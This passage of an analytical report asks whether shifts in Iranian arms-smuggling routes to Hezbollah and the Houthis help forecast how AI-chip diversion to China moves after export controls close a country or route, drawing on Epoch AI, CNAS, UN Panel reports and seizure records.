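# Do Shifts in Iranian Arms-Smuggling Routes Predict How AI Chip Diversion Moves When a Country or Shipping Route Is Closed?

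## What is being compared, and what a useful forecast would have to say

Iran's arms shipments to Hezbollah and the diversion of American AI chips to China are both flows of controlled goods that governments try to stop between source and recipient. Hezbollah is an armed movement and political party in Lebanon that Iran has equipped since the 1980s. AI chips are the processors that train and run large AI models. The US company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and since October 2022 exporters have needed a US licence to send the most powerful of them to China. Reports since 2025 describe Iran looking for new ways to reach Lebanon after it lost its land route through Syria. People who run or study export controls would like to know whether chip smugglers also switch to another country when one closes.

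Until rebels overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024, a truck carrying rockets could enter Syria from Iraq and drive on towards the Lebanese border. The government was an ally of Iran and protected the route.

In the chip trade, by contrast, diversion can begin with a lawful sale. A data-centre company in Malaysia might buy and receive servers full of Nvidia chips, and some months later part of the equipment could be running in China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how many chips reach China illegally, includes an alleged case roughly like this. According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider with data centres in Malaysia, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own inventory of the company's sites found about 86,000. The shortfall of about 50,000 chips does not prove that they went to China, and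 Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

### Terms and kinds of displacement

Interdiction means stopping goods on their way, by patrol, inspection, seizure or attack. Diversion means sending legally sold goods on to a buyer or country not covered by a licence. This describes the Malaysian servers but not the rockets, which were never part of lawful trade. Transshipment means moving goods through a third country on the way to their final destination. It is legal in itself and a large part of the business of ports such as Singapore. It becomes part of a diversion only when the shipping papers give a false final destination or the buyer breaks the terms of the sale.

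A closure is any measure or event that makes a route or country much harder to use, such as a licence rule, a crackdown or a change of government. Closure and interdiction can occur separately. The fall of the Syrian government closed a road without anyone having to stop a particular truck, and a navy can repeatedly seize boats on a sea route that stays open.

Displacement may follow, meaning that the illegal activity moves after pressure on its original form. It can move in four ways, and a smuggler can combine them.

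The most familiar shift is a move to another place, as when a broker who bought servers through Malaysia starts buying them through a neighbouring country. A change in the means of transport, such as from truck to ship, can leave the sender, the recipient and even the countries involved the same. A change of method keeps the place and the transport but alters how the smuggler obtains or disguises the goods. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study from a Washington think tank, describes two methods that the chip trade can switch between. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company as a front, buy large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers, and send on a portion. Both methods can operate in the same city.

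The remaining kind is a move to another legal form. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent time on one in a foreign data centre and use it over a network, which export lawyers call remote access. As of April 2026, Epoch AI described this as generally permitted under US rules, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, said it issued its November 2026 rule because cloud computing had made American chips increasingly usable from a distance (BIS, 2026). Weapons have almost no equivalent to remote access, because a rocket is useful to Hezbollah only if it is within range of its target.

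The simplest theory of displacement is the route-switching model, which holds that when a route becomes riskier, smugglers keep up the flow by moving to the next cheapest one. The basic model covers places and means of transport. It could also cover renting, but only if a rental contract is treated as another "route" with its own price and risk, and if someone can estimate that price.

### How an AI server reaches a data centre

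Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 processor in Taiwan. An assembler such as Supermicro, Dell or Asus then builds the processors into servers with memory, power supplies, cooling and network connections. Large customers may buy from the assembler or from Nvidia directly, and smaller ones go through distributors and resellers. The servers end up in a data centre, whose operator may use them itself or rent them to others.

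Each sale along this chain further separates the chip's designer from its end user. CNAS adds that AI chip companies typically lack arms manufacturers' long experience of exporting sensitive goods. Middlemen also matter at the far end of the chain. Epoch AI found that all known diversion cases had passed through them, and it notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so sellers there can advertise. CNAS researchers counted 132 listings in a non-exhaustive search of three Chinese online marketplaces.

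AI servers usually travel as ordinary commercial freight, which is what they are for most of the journey. Thousands of identical machines move lawfully between the same airports and warehouses. Servers are also valuable for their size. CNAS cites a $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips, or $50,000 a chip. At eight chips per server, a common arrangement, that is 300 machines, few enough for a normal air-cargo booking and expensive enough to make the freight charge trivial. A customs officer who opens a crate of rockets can tell that it is contraband, but a crate of servers with papers for Malaysia is a legal import, and whether it is also the first leg of a crime depends on what someone does with the servers later.

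For this reason, most pressure on the chip trade comes from licence rules, customer checks and prosecutions after the event, and comparatively little from searches in transit. The means of transport, which is so important in weapons smuggling, may hardly matter for chips. A smuggler whose cargo already travels by scheduled freight would gain much more from changing the buyer named on the invoice than from changing the vehicle.

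### US chip controls before November 2026

On October 7, 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced computing chips, and computers containing them, to China, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. The requirement covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips, so Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links. The October 2023 revision closed that gap by dropping the link-speed test. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not to Malaysia or Singapore.

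Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new limits. China bought nearly $18 billion worth of them, which Epoch AI converts to about 220,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, a unit that allows weak and strong processors to be added together. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 too, which in practice halted sales. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* dates the reversal to three months later. China in turn restricted H20 imports, so the legal trade did not simply resume.

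The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, during the ban on H20 sales. The figure is only weak evidence of displacement (buyers who had lost the H20 turning to the black market) because there is no matching figure for the months before the ban. Epoch AI's simulation assumes that individual sellers could handle more chips during the ban, but that assumption comes from the same newspaper report, so it doesn't independently confirm a surge. Also, the chip in greatest demand was Nvidia's B200, which is far more powerful than the H20 and had never been legal to sell to China.

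Until January 15, 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that applicants should expect a refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The main limit is a total processing performance below 21,000. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The B200 scores about 36,000 and still doesn't qualify for case-by-case review. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to US customers, and a US laboratory must test samples before export. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so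 a chip made in Taiwan must first be shipped there, incurring a 25% tariff, and then back across the Pacific to China.

Few chips took this route at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then China's limits were tighter than the American ones. Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, began to admit H200s under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that each approved company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips and that most of it had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), citing two unnamed people,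 reported that about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in early November.

Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company was no longer shipping licensed data-centre products of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and had left them out of its sales guidance. Kress gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Spread over the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. Either most of the stock did not yet count as sales or the stockpile figure is too high.

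If the number is even roughly right, the H200s in Hong Kong would nearly match Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025, which is 660,000 H100-equivalents. An H200 counts as about one. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law these chips have already arrived, and Beijing is holding them back. This matters for any forecast about smuggling because a decision by Beijing to let them in could shrink the black market for older chips in the same month as a closure in South-East Asia, and an observer might attribute the change to the wrong government.

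### Controls by destination, headquarters and end use

A control by destination depends on where the goods are going. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, and a controlled chip bound for any country on that list needs a licence, whoever the buyer is. Malaysia was under no such control in practice before November 2026. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule imposed a worldwide licence requirement on paper from January 2025, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller could therefore ship to a genuine Malaysian company without a licence, but sending the same server on from Malaysia to China still required one.

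Under the control by headquarters, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau has needed a licence since November 17, 2023 for advanced chips anywhere in the world, including at a subsidiary in Malaysia. The non-enforcement announcement of 2025 left exporters unsure whether this still held. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes the guidance of May 31, 2026, in which BIS told them that it did. Under the January 2026 policy, a Chinese company may have a fair chance of a licence for H200s delivered to China, while its subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial for the same chips.

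An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the goods, and usually on what the seller knows about that use. Supercomputing was an early example of a controlled end use. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, adds the supply of large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies from data centres anywhere, alongside a destination control on five countries.

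Each type of control tends to displace smuggling in a different way. A destination control on one country gives smugglers a reason to move to another. A headquarters control gives them no reason to favour one country over its neighbour, but it makes an owner with no visible Chinese parent more valuable. An end-use control raises the value of a customer whose purpose is hard to check. "Closing Malaysia" is therefore too vague to forecast from, because the likely kind of displacement depends on which control is used.

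### Three tests for a forecast

A usable model should predict where the flow goes, how soon it gets there and how much of it remains. "Smugglers will adapt" predicts none of these, and almost any later event would be consistent with it.

The forecast has to name the country the trade will move to, or at least a short list, before the evidence comes in. It should also be more accurate than simply guessing the largest hub still open. And it has to cover the other kinds of displacement. If Chinese companies respond to a closure by renting chips in Japan, a forecast of smuggling through Vietnam has failed, even if it correctly predicted that they would keep obtaining computing power.

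A forecast has to get the timing right because rules change quickly. The H20 ban lasted about three months, so correctly predicting where smugglers would settle after a year would not have helped anyone enforce it. Evidence also emerges late. Epoch AI points to a long gap between BIS's hold on one suspect buyer's servers and the indictment that made the allegations public. A fair test therefore has to use the date the goods moved, which investigators may establish only years later.

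The share that survives is the hardest of the three to measure. Suppose 100 servers a month reach China, 60 through one country and 40 through others. After a closure, 10 go through the first country and 70 through the others. The closed route has lost 50 servers and 30 have reappeared elsewhere, so displacement is 60%, while the total has fallen from 100 to 80. Someone who tracked only the closed country would overestimate the closure's effect, while someone who tracked only its neighbours would conclude that it had achieved nothing.

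Real totals are much less clear. Epoch AI's 90% range for chips smuggled through 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so the top is more than five times the bottom. Much of that uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of diversion becomes known, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. The flow could therefore fall by half without the drop being detectable in the published estimates. Counts of seizures and prosecutions are not an easy substitute, because they rise both when smuggling grows and when the authorities look harder. A forecast that the flow will survive is testable only for something narrower that someone measures, such as recorded exports of servers from one country to another or the black-market price of a particular chip.

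## Iranian arms for Lebanon: reports of a move from land to sea, then of trucks again

It is unclear whether Iran's arms shipments to Lebanon moved from land to sea after its land corridor through Syria closed in December 2024. Four months later, news outlets in several countries reported that the weapons were now going by sea, as the route-switching model would predict. The case for treating Iran as a guide to smuggling routes rests on this apparent switch. But Iranian cargo ships had been calling at Syrian ports for years while the trucks were running, and the best-documented seizures since the closure all took place on land.

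### The corridor and the ships that ran beside it

The corridor ran more than 1,800 kilometres through Iraq and Syria to Lebanon, according to the Alma Research Center, an Israeli institute that studies threats on Israel's northern border. Israel National News published the center's analysis in 2025.

The Quds Force, the foreign operations branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, has always had routes into Lebanon besides the road. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Probes for New Maritime Routes Into Lebanon* (2025), an opinion article in a shipping magazine, describes three: ships to the Beirut docks until the port explosion of August 2020, cargo flights to Beirut airport, and trucks across the Syrian border. Some of the trucks' cargo had reached Syria through the port of Latakia or Damascus airport. The article adds that Unit 190, the Quds Force's smuggling arm, splits its shipments among several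 routes and seems to expect to lose some shipments.

The first widely repeated report of a move to sea appeared in the British newspaper *The Telegraph* on March 14, 2024, while the land corridor was still open. The newspaper reported that Iran had moved arms onto ships because Israeli strikes were disrupting the road. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Uses EU Ports and False Documents to Smuggle Arms to Hezbollah* (2024) traces this claim to an Israeli intelligence source and an independent analyst based in Israel. They named five Iranian container ships that declared European destinations and stopped at Latakia on the way. Tracking data confirmed that one of them had made the European circuit, but it cannot show what a ship unloaded.

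Other outlets then carried versions of the story, which made it look better supported than it was. Topalian's *Iran smuggles weapons to Hizbullah by sea via Syrian ports*, published by Al-Fassel, a news site funded by the US government, cited the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. But Asharq Al-Awsat's article, *Iran Using EU Ports to Transfer Weapons to Hezbollah*, relayed *The Telegraph*. Topalian's article did add two named sources. Mustafa al-Nuaimi, a researcher on Iran, said sea smuggling had increased after air strikes around Albu Kamal, on the Syrian–Iraqi border. Malik al-Kurdi, a former Syrian naval officer who defected in 2011, agreed that it had intensified but said it had been going on since 2012.

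How often the ships came is a better test. Daraj's *From Espionage to Arms Deliveries* (2025) presents an investigation by the Belgian newspaper *De Tijd* and its partners, who followed six Iranian container ships, four of them on *The Telegraph*'s list. The six ships stopped in Syria at least 26 times between June 2022 and October 2024, or almost once a month. This service was already running more than a year before the Gaza war began in October 2023, so strikes on the road in early 2024 did not create it, though they may have led to more weapons being carried on the ships.

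The road also stayed in use. On March 15, the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update* (2024), a bulletin from a Washington research group, listed both *The Telegraph*'s claim and a probable Israeli drone strike on a truck carrying weapons near Albu Kamal.

Nobody caught the ships with arms on board. Belgian authorities searched one of them, the Azargoun, at Antwerp on June 30, 2024, using container numbers the Americans had supplied, and found nothing. The search is weak evidence about whether the ship had carried arms, because the suspected unloading took place in Syria, before the ships reached Europe.

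### The fall of Assad closed the sea route too

President Bashar al-Assad fell on December 8, 2024, and Syria's new leaders said they would not let weapons pass through the country. Iran lost Latakia and Damascus airport along with the road. The sea route described in 2024 was never a real alternative to Syria, because it also depended on a friendly Syria, where shipments landed before crossing the same border into Lebanon. Alma assessed in spring 2025 that the air and sea routes through Syria were completely blocked, but that smuggling continued on some land routes near the Lebanese border.

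The movements of the six container ships fit this account, but European sanctions could also explain them. By April 2025 the ships had stopped visiting Syria and were sailing to countries such as China, India and the United Arab Emirates. However, *De Tijd*'s count of Syrian visits ends in October 2024, before the rebels won. In November the European Union imposed sanctions on Iran's state shipping line, which kept the ships out of Antwerp. If revenue from the European trade had been paying for the voyage, losing it could also have ended the Syrian stops.

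### One unnamed official and many headlines

The claim that Iran had turned to the sea after Assad's fall dates from April 8, 2025. An unnamed "Western security source" told Al Arabiya and its sister channel Al-Hadath that Hezbollah had regained control of the port of Beirut and was bringing in Iranian weapons there. The Saudi state, a regional rival of Iran, owns both channels. Long War Journal's *Iran reportedly smuggling weapons to Hezbollah via Beirut port* (2025) recounts the claims that shipments came directly or through other countries, that two Quds Force units oversaw them, and that a senior Hezbollah official, Wafiq Safa, ran a network of helpers among the port's customs officers and inspectors. The journal belongs to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran.

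Iran International is a London-based broadcaster opposed to the Iranian government. Its *Iran’s Quds Force oversees weapons transfers to Hezbollah via sea* gave longer quotations and noted that Intelli Times, an Israeli intelligence site, had reported the same about the two units. According to The Maritime Executive, the leak did not specify what had arrived or when. The magazine suspected that US authorities were behind the leak and meant it as a warning to Lebanon and Hezbollah.

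At least one retelling stated the claim more strongly than the unnamed official's published quotations do. This is Beirut's *Western Sources Warn About Arms Trafficking via the Port of Beirut* said Iran and Hezbollah were "turning exclusively to the sea", while Ynetnews' *Iran shifting to sea routes to smuggle weapons to Hezbollah* attributed the claim of a shift to the official. The Jerusalem Post found a second unnamed Western source, who spoke only of several attempts to smuggle weapons through the port.

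Lebanese officials rejected the story. Fayez Rasamny, the minister responsible for ports, toured the docks with reporters the next day. He conceded that violations occasionally occurred, but said, "If there's anything, give us proof." Sources in the prime minister's office said it had received no foreign intelligence about the port. *Rasamny* (2025), from Lebanon's state-run National News Agency, reports that the minister nevertheless told the port's security agencies to tighten their procedures. L'Orient Today's *After al-Arabiya's Hezbollah statements, Rassamny unveils Beirut port 'security plan'* reports that Hassan Fadlallah, a Hezbollah member of parliament, called the allegations lies.

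These denials are not strong evidence either. Lebanese ministers had led similar press tours of Beirut airport in 2018 and 2024 after reports of weapons there, and a guided tour is less thorough than a search. Some circumstantial evidence also supported the claim. The Israeli military said that a Hezbollah naval commander it killed in March 2025 had helped move weapons through "maritime channels". Alma thought it highly probable that Hezbollah had been developing a smuggling fleet under civilian cover in recent years, so the project would have begun before the corridor closed. Neither the military nor Alma identified a shipment that had reached Lebanon by sea since December 2024.

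Analysts also differed on how good a substitute the ports were. In *Iran Update, August 7, 2025*, Borens, Wells and colleagues (2025) judged that smuggling through the ports was harder than using the land crossings had been under Assad, and they expected resupply to be relatively slow and inefficient. The Maritime Executive had written in April that sea routes offered a lower chance of interdiction. The two judgements are compatible, because Borens and colleagues were comparing the ports with the crossings Iran had lost, while the magazine was comparing them with the land and air routes that remained.

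Reports from late 2025 add Turkey as a route. Ynetnews' *How Iran revived its Hezbollah smuggling network* draws on the Meir Amit center, an Israeli institute, and describes networks through Turkey and Iraq, more use of civilian shipping, and components sent in pieces for assembly in Lebanon. It gives no figure for weapons. Its only large number is a US Treasury estimate that Iran had sent about $1 billion in funds since the start of the year. The Maritime Executive's *Op-ED* (2025), from December, predicted that small coastal ships would load in Turkey and use Lebanon's minor ports, while the big container ports would take only smaller and dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses). Eight months after the original claim, the article still described most of this as something Iran would probably try.

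### What Syria and Lebanon have seized

Confirmed seizures don't match the reports of a move to sea. The Long War Journal lists a series of Syrian operations from December 2025 onwards, none at a port. In July 2026, Syrian customs officers found grenades in a car at a crossing into Lebanon, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Says It Seized Arms Shipment Bound for Lebanon* (2026).

Lebanese forces made three more finds that autumn. They stopped a truck full of explosives on the main road from the Bekaa Valley to Beirut (Associated Press, *Lebanon's PM vows thorough investigation after explosives-laden truck seized at checkpoint*, 2026). A few days later, soldiers intercepted a load in the border mountains, which a judicial source said a donkey had been carrying (Naharnet, *New explosives shipment seized, this time on a 'donkey'*, 2026). A third load had entered from Syria through an illegal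 crossing point (Naharnet, *Army arrests 3 accused of smuggling 264 kg of explosives*, 2026).

| Date | Place | Goods | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 3, 2025 | Near Damascus | 1,250 mines | Long War Journal |
| December 10, 2025 | Eastern Daraa, southern Syria | 46 anti-tank missiles | Long War Journal |
| January 26, 2026 | Homs governorate | 9 anti-tank missiles, 68 grenade-launcher warheads, 2 rockets | Long War Journal |
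| March 14 and 20, 2026 | Syrian–Lebanese border | 5 anti-tank missiles; small arms and explosives | Long War Journal |
| April 16, 2026 (announced) | Syria | 6,000 detonators | Long War Journal |
| July 7, 2026 | Al-Tanf, Syrian–Iraqi border | Drones, anti-tank missiles, cruise-missile parts | Long War Journal |
| July 21, 2026 (announced) | Jdeidet Yabous, Syrian–Lebanese border | 226 grenades | Asharq Al-Awsat |
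| Early October 2026 | Dahr al-Baidar, inside Lebanon | 780 kg of explosives | Associated Press |
| About October 12, 2026 | Al-Qasr, Syrian–Lebanese border | About 200 kg of explosives | Naharnet |
| November 2026 | Lebanon's northern and eastern borders | About 264 kg of explosives | Naharnet |

Most of these finds are poor evidence of a supply line from Iran. Alma reported in 2025 that Hezbollah was buying weapons left behind by the former Syrian army, and that Iranian arms meant for the group were apparently stuck in stores around Homs. The anti-tank missiles seized before July 2026 were of Soviet design and could easily have come from such stockpiles. Hezbollah later acknowledged that the October truck was its own, but the truck was travelling from Baalbek to Beirut, so its route does not show how the explosives entered Lebanon. A Lebanese security source described the men arrested in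 November as civilian smugglers with no party affiliation.

On November 26, 2026, The Yeshiva World's *Lebanese Army Says Iranian Shipment For Hezbollah Was Hidden Beneath Vegetables* (2026) reported another shipment found in a truck, without giving the place or quantity.

The al-Tanf shipment is much stronger evidence. The Institute for the Study of War says it contained hundreds of small attack drones and drone components, parts of Iranian Paveh-351 cruise missiles, and dozens of Iranian Almas anti-tank missiles. The Almas missiles were made in 2026, so they could not have been stored in Syria since Assad's rule.

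### The oil trucks

The truck at al-Tanf was there because of a different closure, that of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. Iran closed the strait after the United States and Israel went to war with it at the end of February 2026, and Iraq, which depends on oil exports, needed another route. Alma Research Center's *The New Oil Route from Iraq to Syria* reports that in late March Iraq's state oil marketer hired four traders to send about 650,000 tonnes of fuel oil a month by road to the Syrian port of Baniyas. The trucks began running in April, and up to about 900 a day reached the port. At Alma's figure of 200 barrels per truck, the contracted volume would need roughly 20,000 trips a month.

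The trucks cross into Syria at al-Tanf, where American troops had a base for years. Their presence had pushed Iranian traffic towards the Albu Kamal crossing, farther north. The United States handed the base to the new Syrian government in February 2026. Alma, which wants Washington to tie its support for the oil route to stricter inspections, concedes that one incident cannot prove the withdrawal made the smuggling possible.

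Syrian officials found the weapons on July 7 and announced the seizure on July 16. Jeles (2026) reported the announcement for SANA, the Syrian state news agency, in *Syria’s Interior Ministry foils weapons shipment destined for Hezbollah militia*. According to the customs authority, officers discovered the weapons during a routine inspection of an oil tanker truck bound for Baniyas, but Asharq Al-Awsat reported that they were searching a suspicious vehicle parked in the border zone. Hezbollah denied any involvement, according to Ya Libnan's *Syria seizes advanced weapons that were bound for Lebanon’s Hezbollah* (2026).

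Syria had reason to publicise the find, since US President Donald Trump was pressing it to help disarm Hezbollah. Iraq's response makes the basic account more credible. Its prime minister ordered a joint investigation with Syria, and an Iraqi official said the driver had accused staff on the Iraqi side of the crossing of collusion. Iraq had an oil route to protect, which gave it good reason to dispute the seizure if it could. The destination is less certain, because the public evidence that the weapons were for Hezbollah comes from the Syrian ministry's investigation.

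### Separating the causes

Smugglers in this history faced at least four different kinds of pressure. Israeli strikes on the land route before December 2024 were ordinary interdiction, which raised the risk of using a route that stayed open. They come closest to what the route-switching model describes. Iran appears to have responded by continuing to use both land and sea. Jason Brodsky of United Against Nuclear Iran, an American pressure group, told Iran International in 2024 that Israeli attacks had driven the smuggling from land to air and then to sea, but the nearly monthly ship visits since 2022 do not fit such a neat sequence.

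Before Assad fell, Iran could send large loads across the border because his government protected them on the Syrian side. Afterwards, Iran had to rely on hired smugglers, corrupt officials or the cover of ordinary trade, all of which favour smaller loads. This change of method may matter more than any change of route.

After the ceasefire of November 2024, Lebanon banned flights from Iran and tightened checks at Beirut airport. Alma found that smugglers now used the air route mainly to move cash, on commercial flights connecting through Iraq or Turkey, so the limits displaced mostly money to third countries.

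The 2026 war had the opposite effect to all of these. For reasons unrelated to Hezbollah's supply, it created heavy lawful traffic that smugglers could use across a country previously closed to them. It also changed what Hezbollah wanted. The group first used drones guided by fibre-optic cable against Israeli forces in March 2026, and the al-Tanf shipment contained drones of this type, so the war may explain the cargo as well as the route.

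### An older corridor through Sudan

Iran once supplied armed groups in the Gaza Strip through Sudan. Weapons went from Sudan into Egypt, across the Sinai Peninsula and into Gaza by tunnel or land crossing. Alma says Iran's activity in Sudan peaked in about 2010 and that the route carried hundreds of rockets and mortar shells, dozens of anti-tank missiles and tons of explosives.

In its 2025 analysis, Alma suggested that Iran might revive the Sudanese leg to supply Lebanon, this time moving the arms on to the Mediterranean coast and then by ship. It thought the arms were more likely to pass through Libya than Egypt on the way to the coast, partly because the border between Sudan and Libya is mostly unmonitored. Most of Sudan's border with Egypt is also unmonitored, but exposure in Egypt would do Iran more diplomatic damage than exposure in divided Libya.

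Alma named no weapons that had reached Lebanon this way, so the example shows how an analyst expects Iran to reason, not what Iran did. It suggests that a dormant route remains somewhat useful, because the organisers already know the ground and may still have contacts there. A model that ranks routes only by distance and the chance of seizure would leave out that experience and the diplomatic consequences.

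### Direction, delay and volume

A forecaster using the route-switching model in December 2024 would probably have predicted a move to the sea. The strongest physical evidence of new Iranian weapons bound for Hezbollah instead turned up in Syria, the country that had closed. Alma's 2025 list of options included reopening the land routes across Syria, but it also included the direct sea route, the route through Sudan and either Libya or Egypt, and the air route. With so many options, the list was almost certain to include the right one. For land, Alma expected Iran to pay local groups for help. The oil convoys did not yet exist, so nobody could have planned around them.

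The forecast of a shift to sea may still prove partly right, since Syrian customs officers at a land crossing can only find what comes by land. But the forecast needs at least one identified sea shipment to support it, and there is none in the 2025 reports. For chips, the al-Tanf case is a reason to watch where lawful server traffic is growing, as well as which countries remain open.

The length of the delay depends on which event it is measured from. The unnamed official's claim came four months after Assad's fall. The al-Tanf seizure came 19 months after his fall, but only about three months after the oil route opened. Each figure is an upper limit on how long Iran took to adapt, because smugglers may have used a route many times before anyone noticed. Alma mentions an unverified report that six earlier shipments had passed through al-Tanf. If that is true, smugglers had adopted the oil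 route within weeks of its opening.

The record is weakest on volume. If the traders met their contracts, more than 60,000 tankers had made the trip by July 7, and officials are known to have found weapons in one. After the October seizure in Lebanon, Naharnet's *Dahr al-Baidar truck seized but 7 others passed through the area* (2026) relayed a newspaper's account of an embassy report that seven more trucks had got past. If accurate, these two reports would mean that one in seven or one in eight trucks was intercepted. Nobody in authority has confirmed the shipments, and neither report gives the amount each truck carried.

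Whether smuggling has increased since 2025 is also uncertain. Borens and colleagues expected slow resupply in August 2025. A year later, Israel National News' *Supposed ceasefire* (2026), citing Israel's Channel 12, quoted a defence source who believed that "many shipments are succeeding without being detected". The flow could have grown as Hezbollah tried to replace what it had lost in the war. But Israel also uses smuggling through Syria to justify its freedom to strike there, so its officials have a reason to stress what gets through. The source gave no number, and there is no count of what crossed before December 2024 to compare one with.

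## Iranian arms for Yemen: what ship seizures and UN inspectors show

Iranian weapons bound for Yemen have been found far more often than those bound for Lebanon. The recipients are the Houthis, an armed movement that seized the Yemeni capital, Sana'a, in 2014 and controls the north-west of the country. The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on them in 2015, and a Panel of Experts reports to the Council on violations. Over the past decade, foreign navies, Yemeni government forces and customs officers have stopped well over a hundred shipments. Smugglers used several land and sea routes at the same time, and the mix of routes has changed repeatedly.

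### The UN Panel's reports

The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) is the most detailed recent account and covers the year to July 2025. The Panel inspected seized goods at Aden, the main port under the recognised government, but had no access to the areas where the weapons were going. By mid-August 2025 it was still waiting for replies to 55 of its 87 official letters. It also had no arms expert, because the UN had not yet filled the post.

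The Council then asked for an extra report on dual-use components and smuggling routes by April 2026, according to Yemen Monitor. In a United Nations transcript from later in the year, a US delegate welcomes the Panel's June 30 report on dual-use items. In between, the committee that oversees the sanctions discussed the Panel's midterm update in informal consultations (United Nations, *Security Council 2140 Committee Considers Midterm Update of Panel of Experts*, 2026). In November 2026 the Council extended the Panel's mandate by a year, asked for six members instead of four, and set an October 2027 deadline for a final report (Xinhua, *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions*, 2026).

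### Four channels side by side

*From Smugglers to Supply Chains*, a study by the Century Foundation, an American think tank, can be used to check the Panel's work. Its researchers built a database of more than 370 items from almost 140 seizures, interviewed about 150 people, and followed ships by satellite and by their tracking signals. The researchers describe four main channels.

The busiest route runs directly from Iran. Dhows, which are traditional sailing vessels, carry the cargo to meeting points off the Yemeni coast. Smaller boats land it in the thinly populated east, and smugglers truck it across the country to Houthi territory. A single load can therefore count as sea or land smuggling depending on where someone stops it. Larger ships have sometimes skipped these transfers. Between October 2023 and May 2024, at least five sailed straight from Iran to the Houthi-held ports of Hodeidah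 and Salif without UN clearance. Levant News' *UN Report* (2024), citing the Panel's report of that year, puts the number of ships that entered without permits at six.

Another supply route runs to Yemen from the Horn of Africa. The Panel traced small boats in Somalia that took weapons to Yemen's southern coast. Djibouti has a container port where cargo from Iran, China and elsewhere can be transferred to dhows. According to the Century Foundation, two alleged Houthi front companies based in Djibouti imported an estimated 7,500 to 8,500 tons of ammonium nitrate and other chemicals between 2023 and 2025. The Houthis also sell surplus guns in Somalia, so a boat caught between Somalia and Yemen may be carrying weapons away from Yemen.

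The third channel is ordinary container freight, mostly from China. It goes to Aden and, since Saudi Arabia eased its restrictions in 2023, to Hodeidah.

The overland channel starts in the ports of Oman and the United Arab Emirates and carries smaller loads. According to the Panel, the goods that regularly cross from Oman include drone control devices, small motors and satellite-navigation units. Long War Journal's *Yemeni officials seize weapons sent to Houthis* (2025) describes a load of Chinese drone parts intercepted at the border in March 2025. Omani officials told the Panel that they guard the border strictly, with fences, patrols, cameras and X-ray machines. But the Panel had already alleged in an earlier report, quoted by TRENDS MENA, that people and companies based in Oman "continue" to supply weapons components by land.

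The Panel wrote that land crossings were "reportedly the primary smuggling routes currently in use", whereas the Century Foundation ranks the direct sea channel highest. They may be counting different things, because many small parcels of electronics could outnumber the dhow loads and still weigh far less. The word "reportedly" also suggests that the Panel was repeating what others had told it.

Seizures over one 14-month period included shipments through the overland, container and Horn of Africa channels. A small dhow that a southern Yemeni militia stopped west of Aden may have been part of the direct channel from Iran. According to The Maritime Executive's *Another Arms Shipment for the Houthis Intercepted by Opposition Faction*, the dhow probably picked up its drone parts from a mother ship offshore, a known technique of Iran's Quds Force.

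| Date | Place and route | Goods | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 5, 2024 | Mahra, the Yemeni province bordering Oman | Carbon fibre suitable for drones and missiles | UN Panel of Experts on Yemen |
| November 25, 2024 | Aden, container from China | Ship-tracking receivers, spectrum analysers | UN Panel of Experts on Yemen |
| January 2025 | Bab al-Mandab strait, shipped through Djibouti | Explosives, detonators | UN Panel of Experts on Yemen |
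| March 2025 | Yemen–Oman border | Chinese drone parts | Long War Journal |
| May 2025 | Djibouti, containers from China bound for Hodeidah | Drones, drone parts | UN Panel of Experts on Yemen |
| June 2025 | At sea, dhow from Djibouti | 750 tons of weapons and parts | UN Panel of Experts on Yemen |
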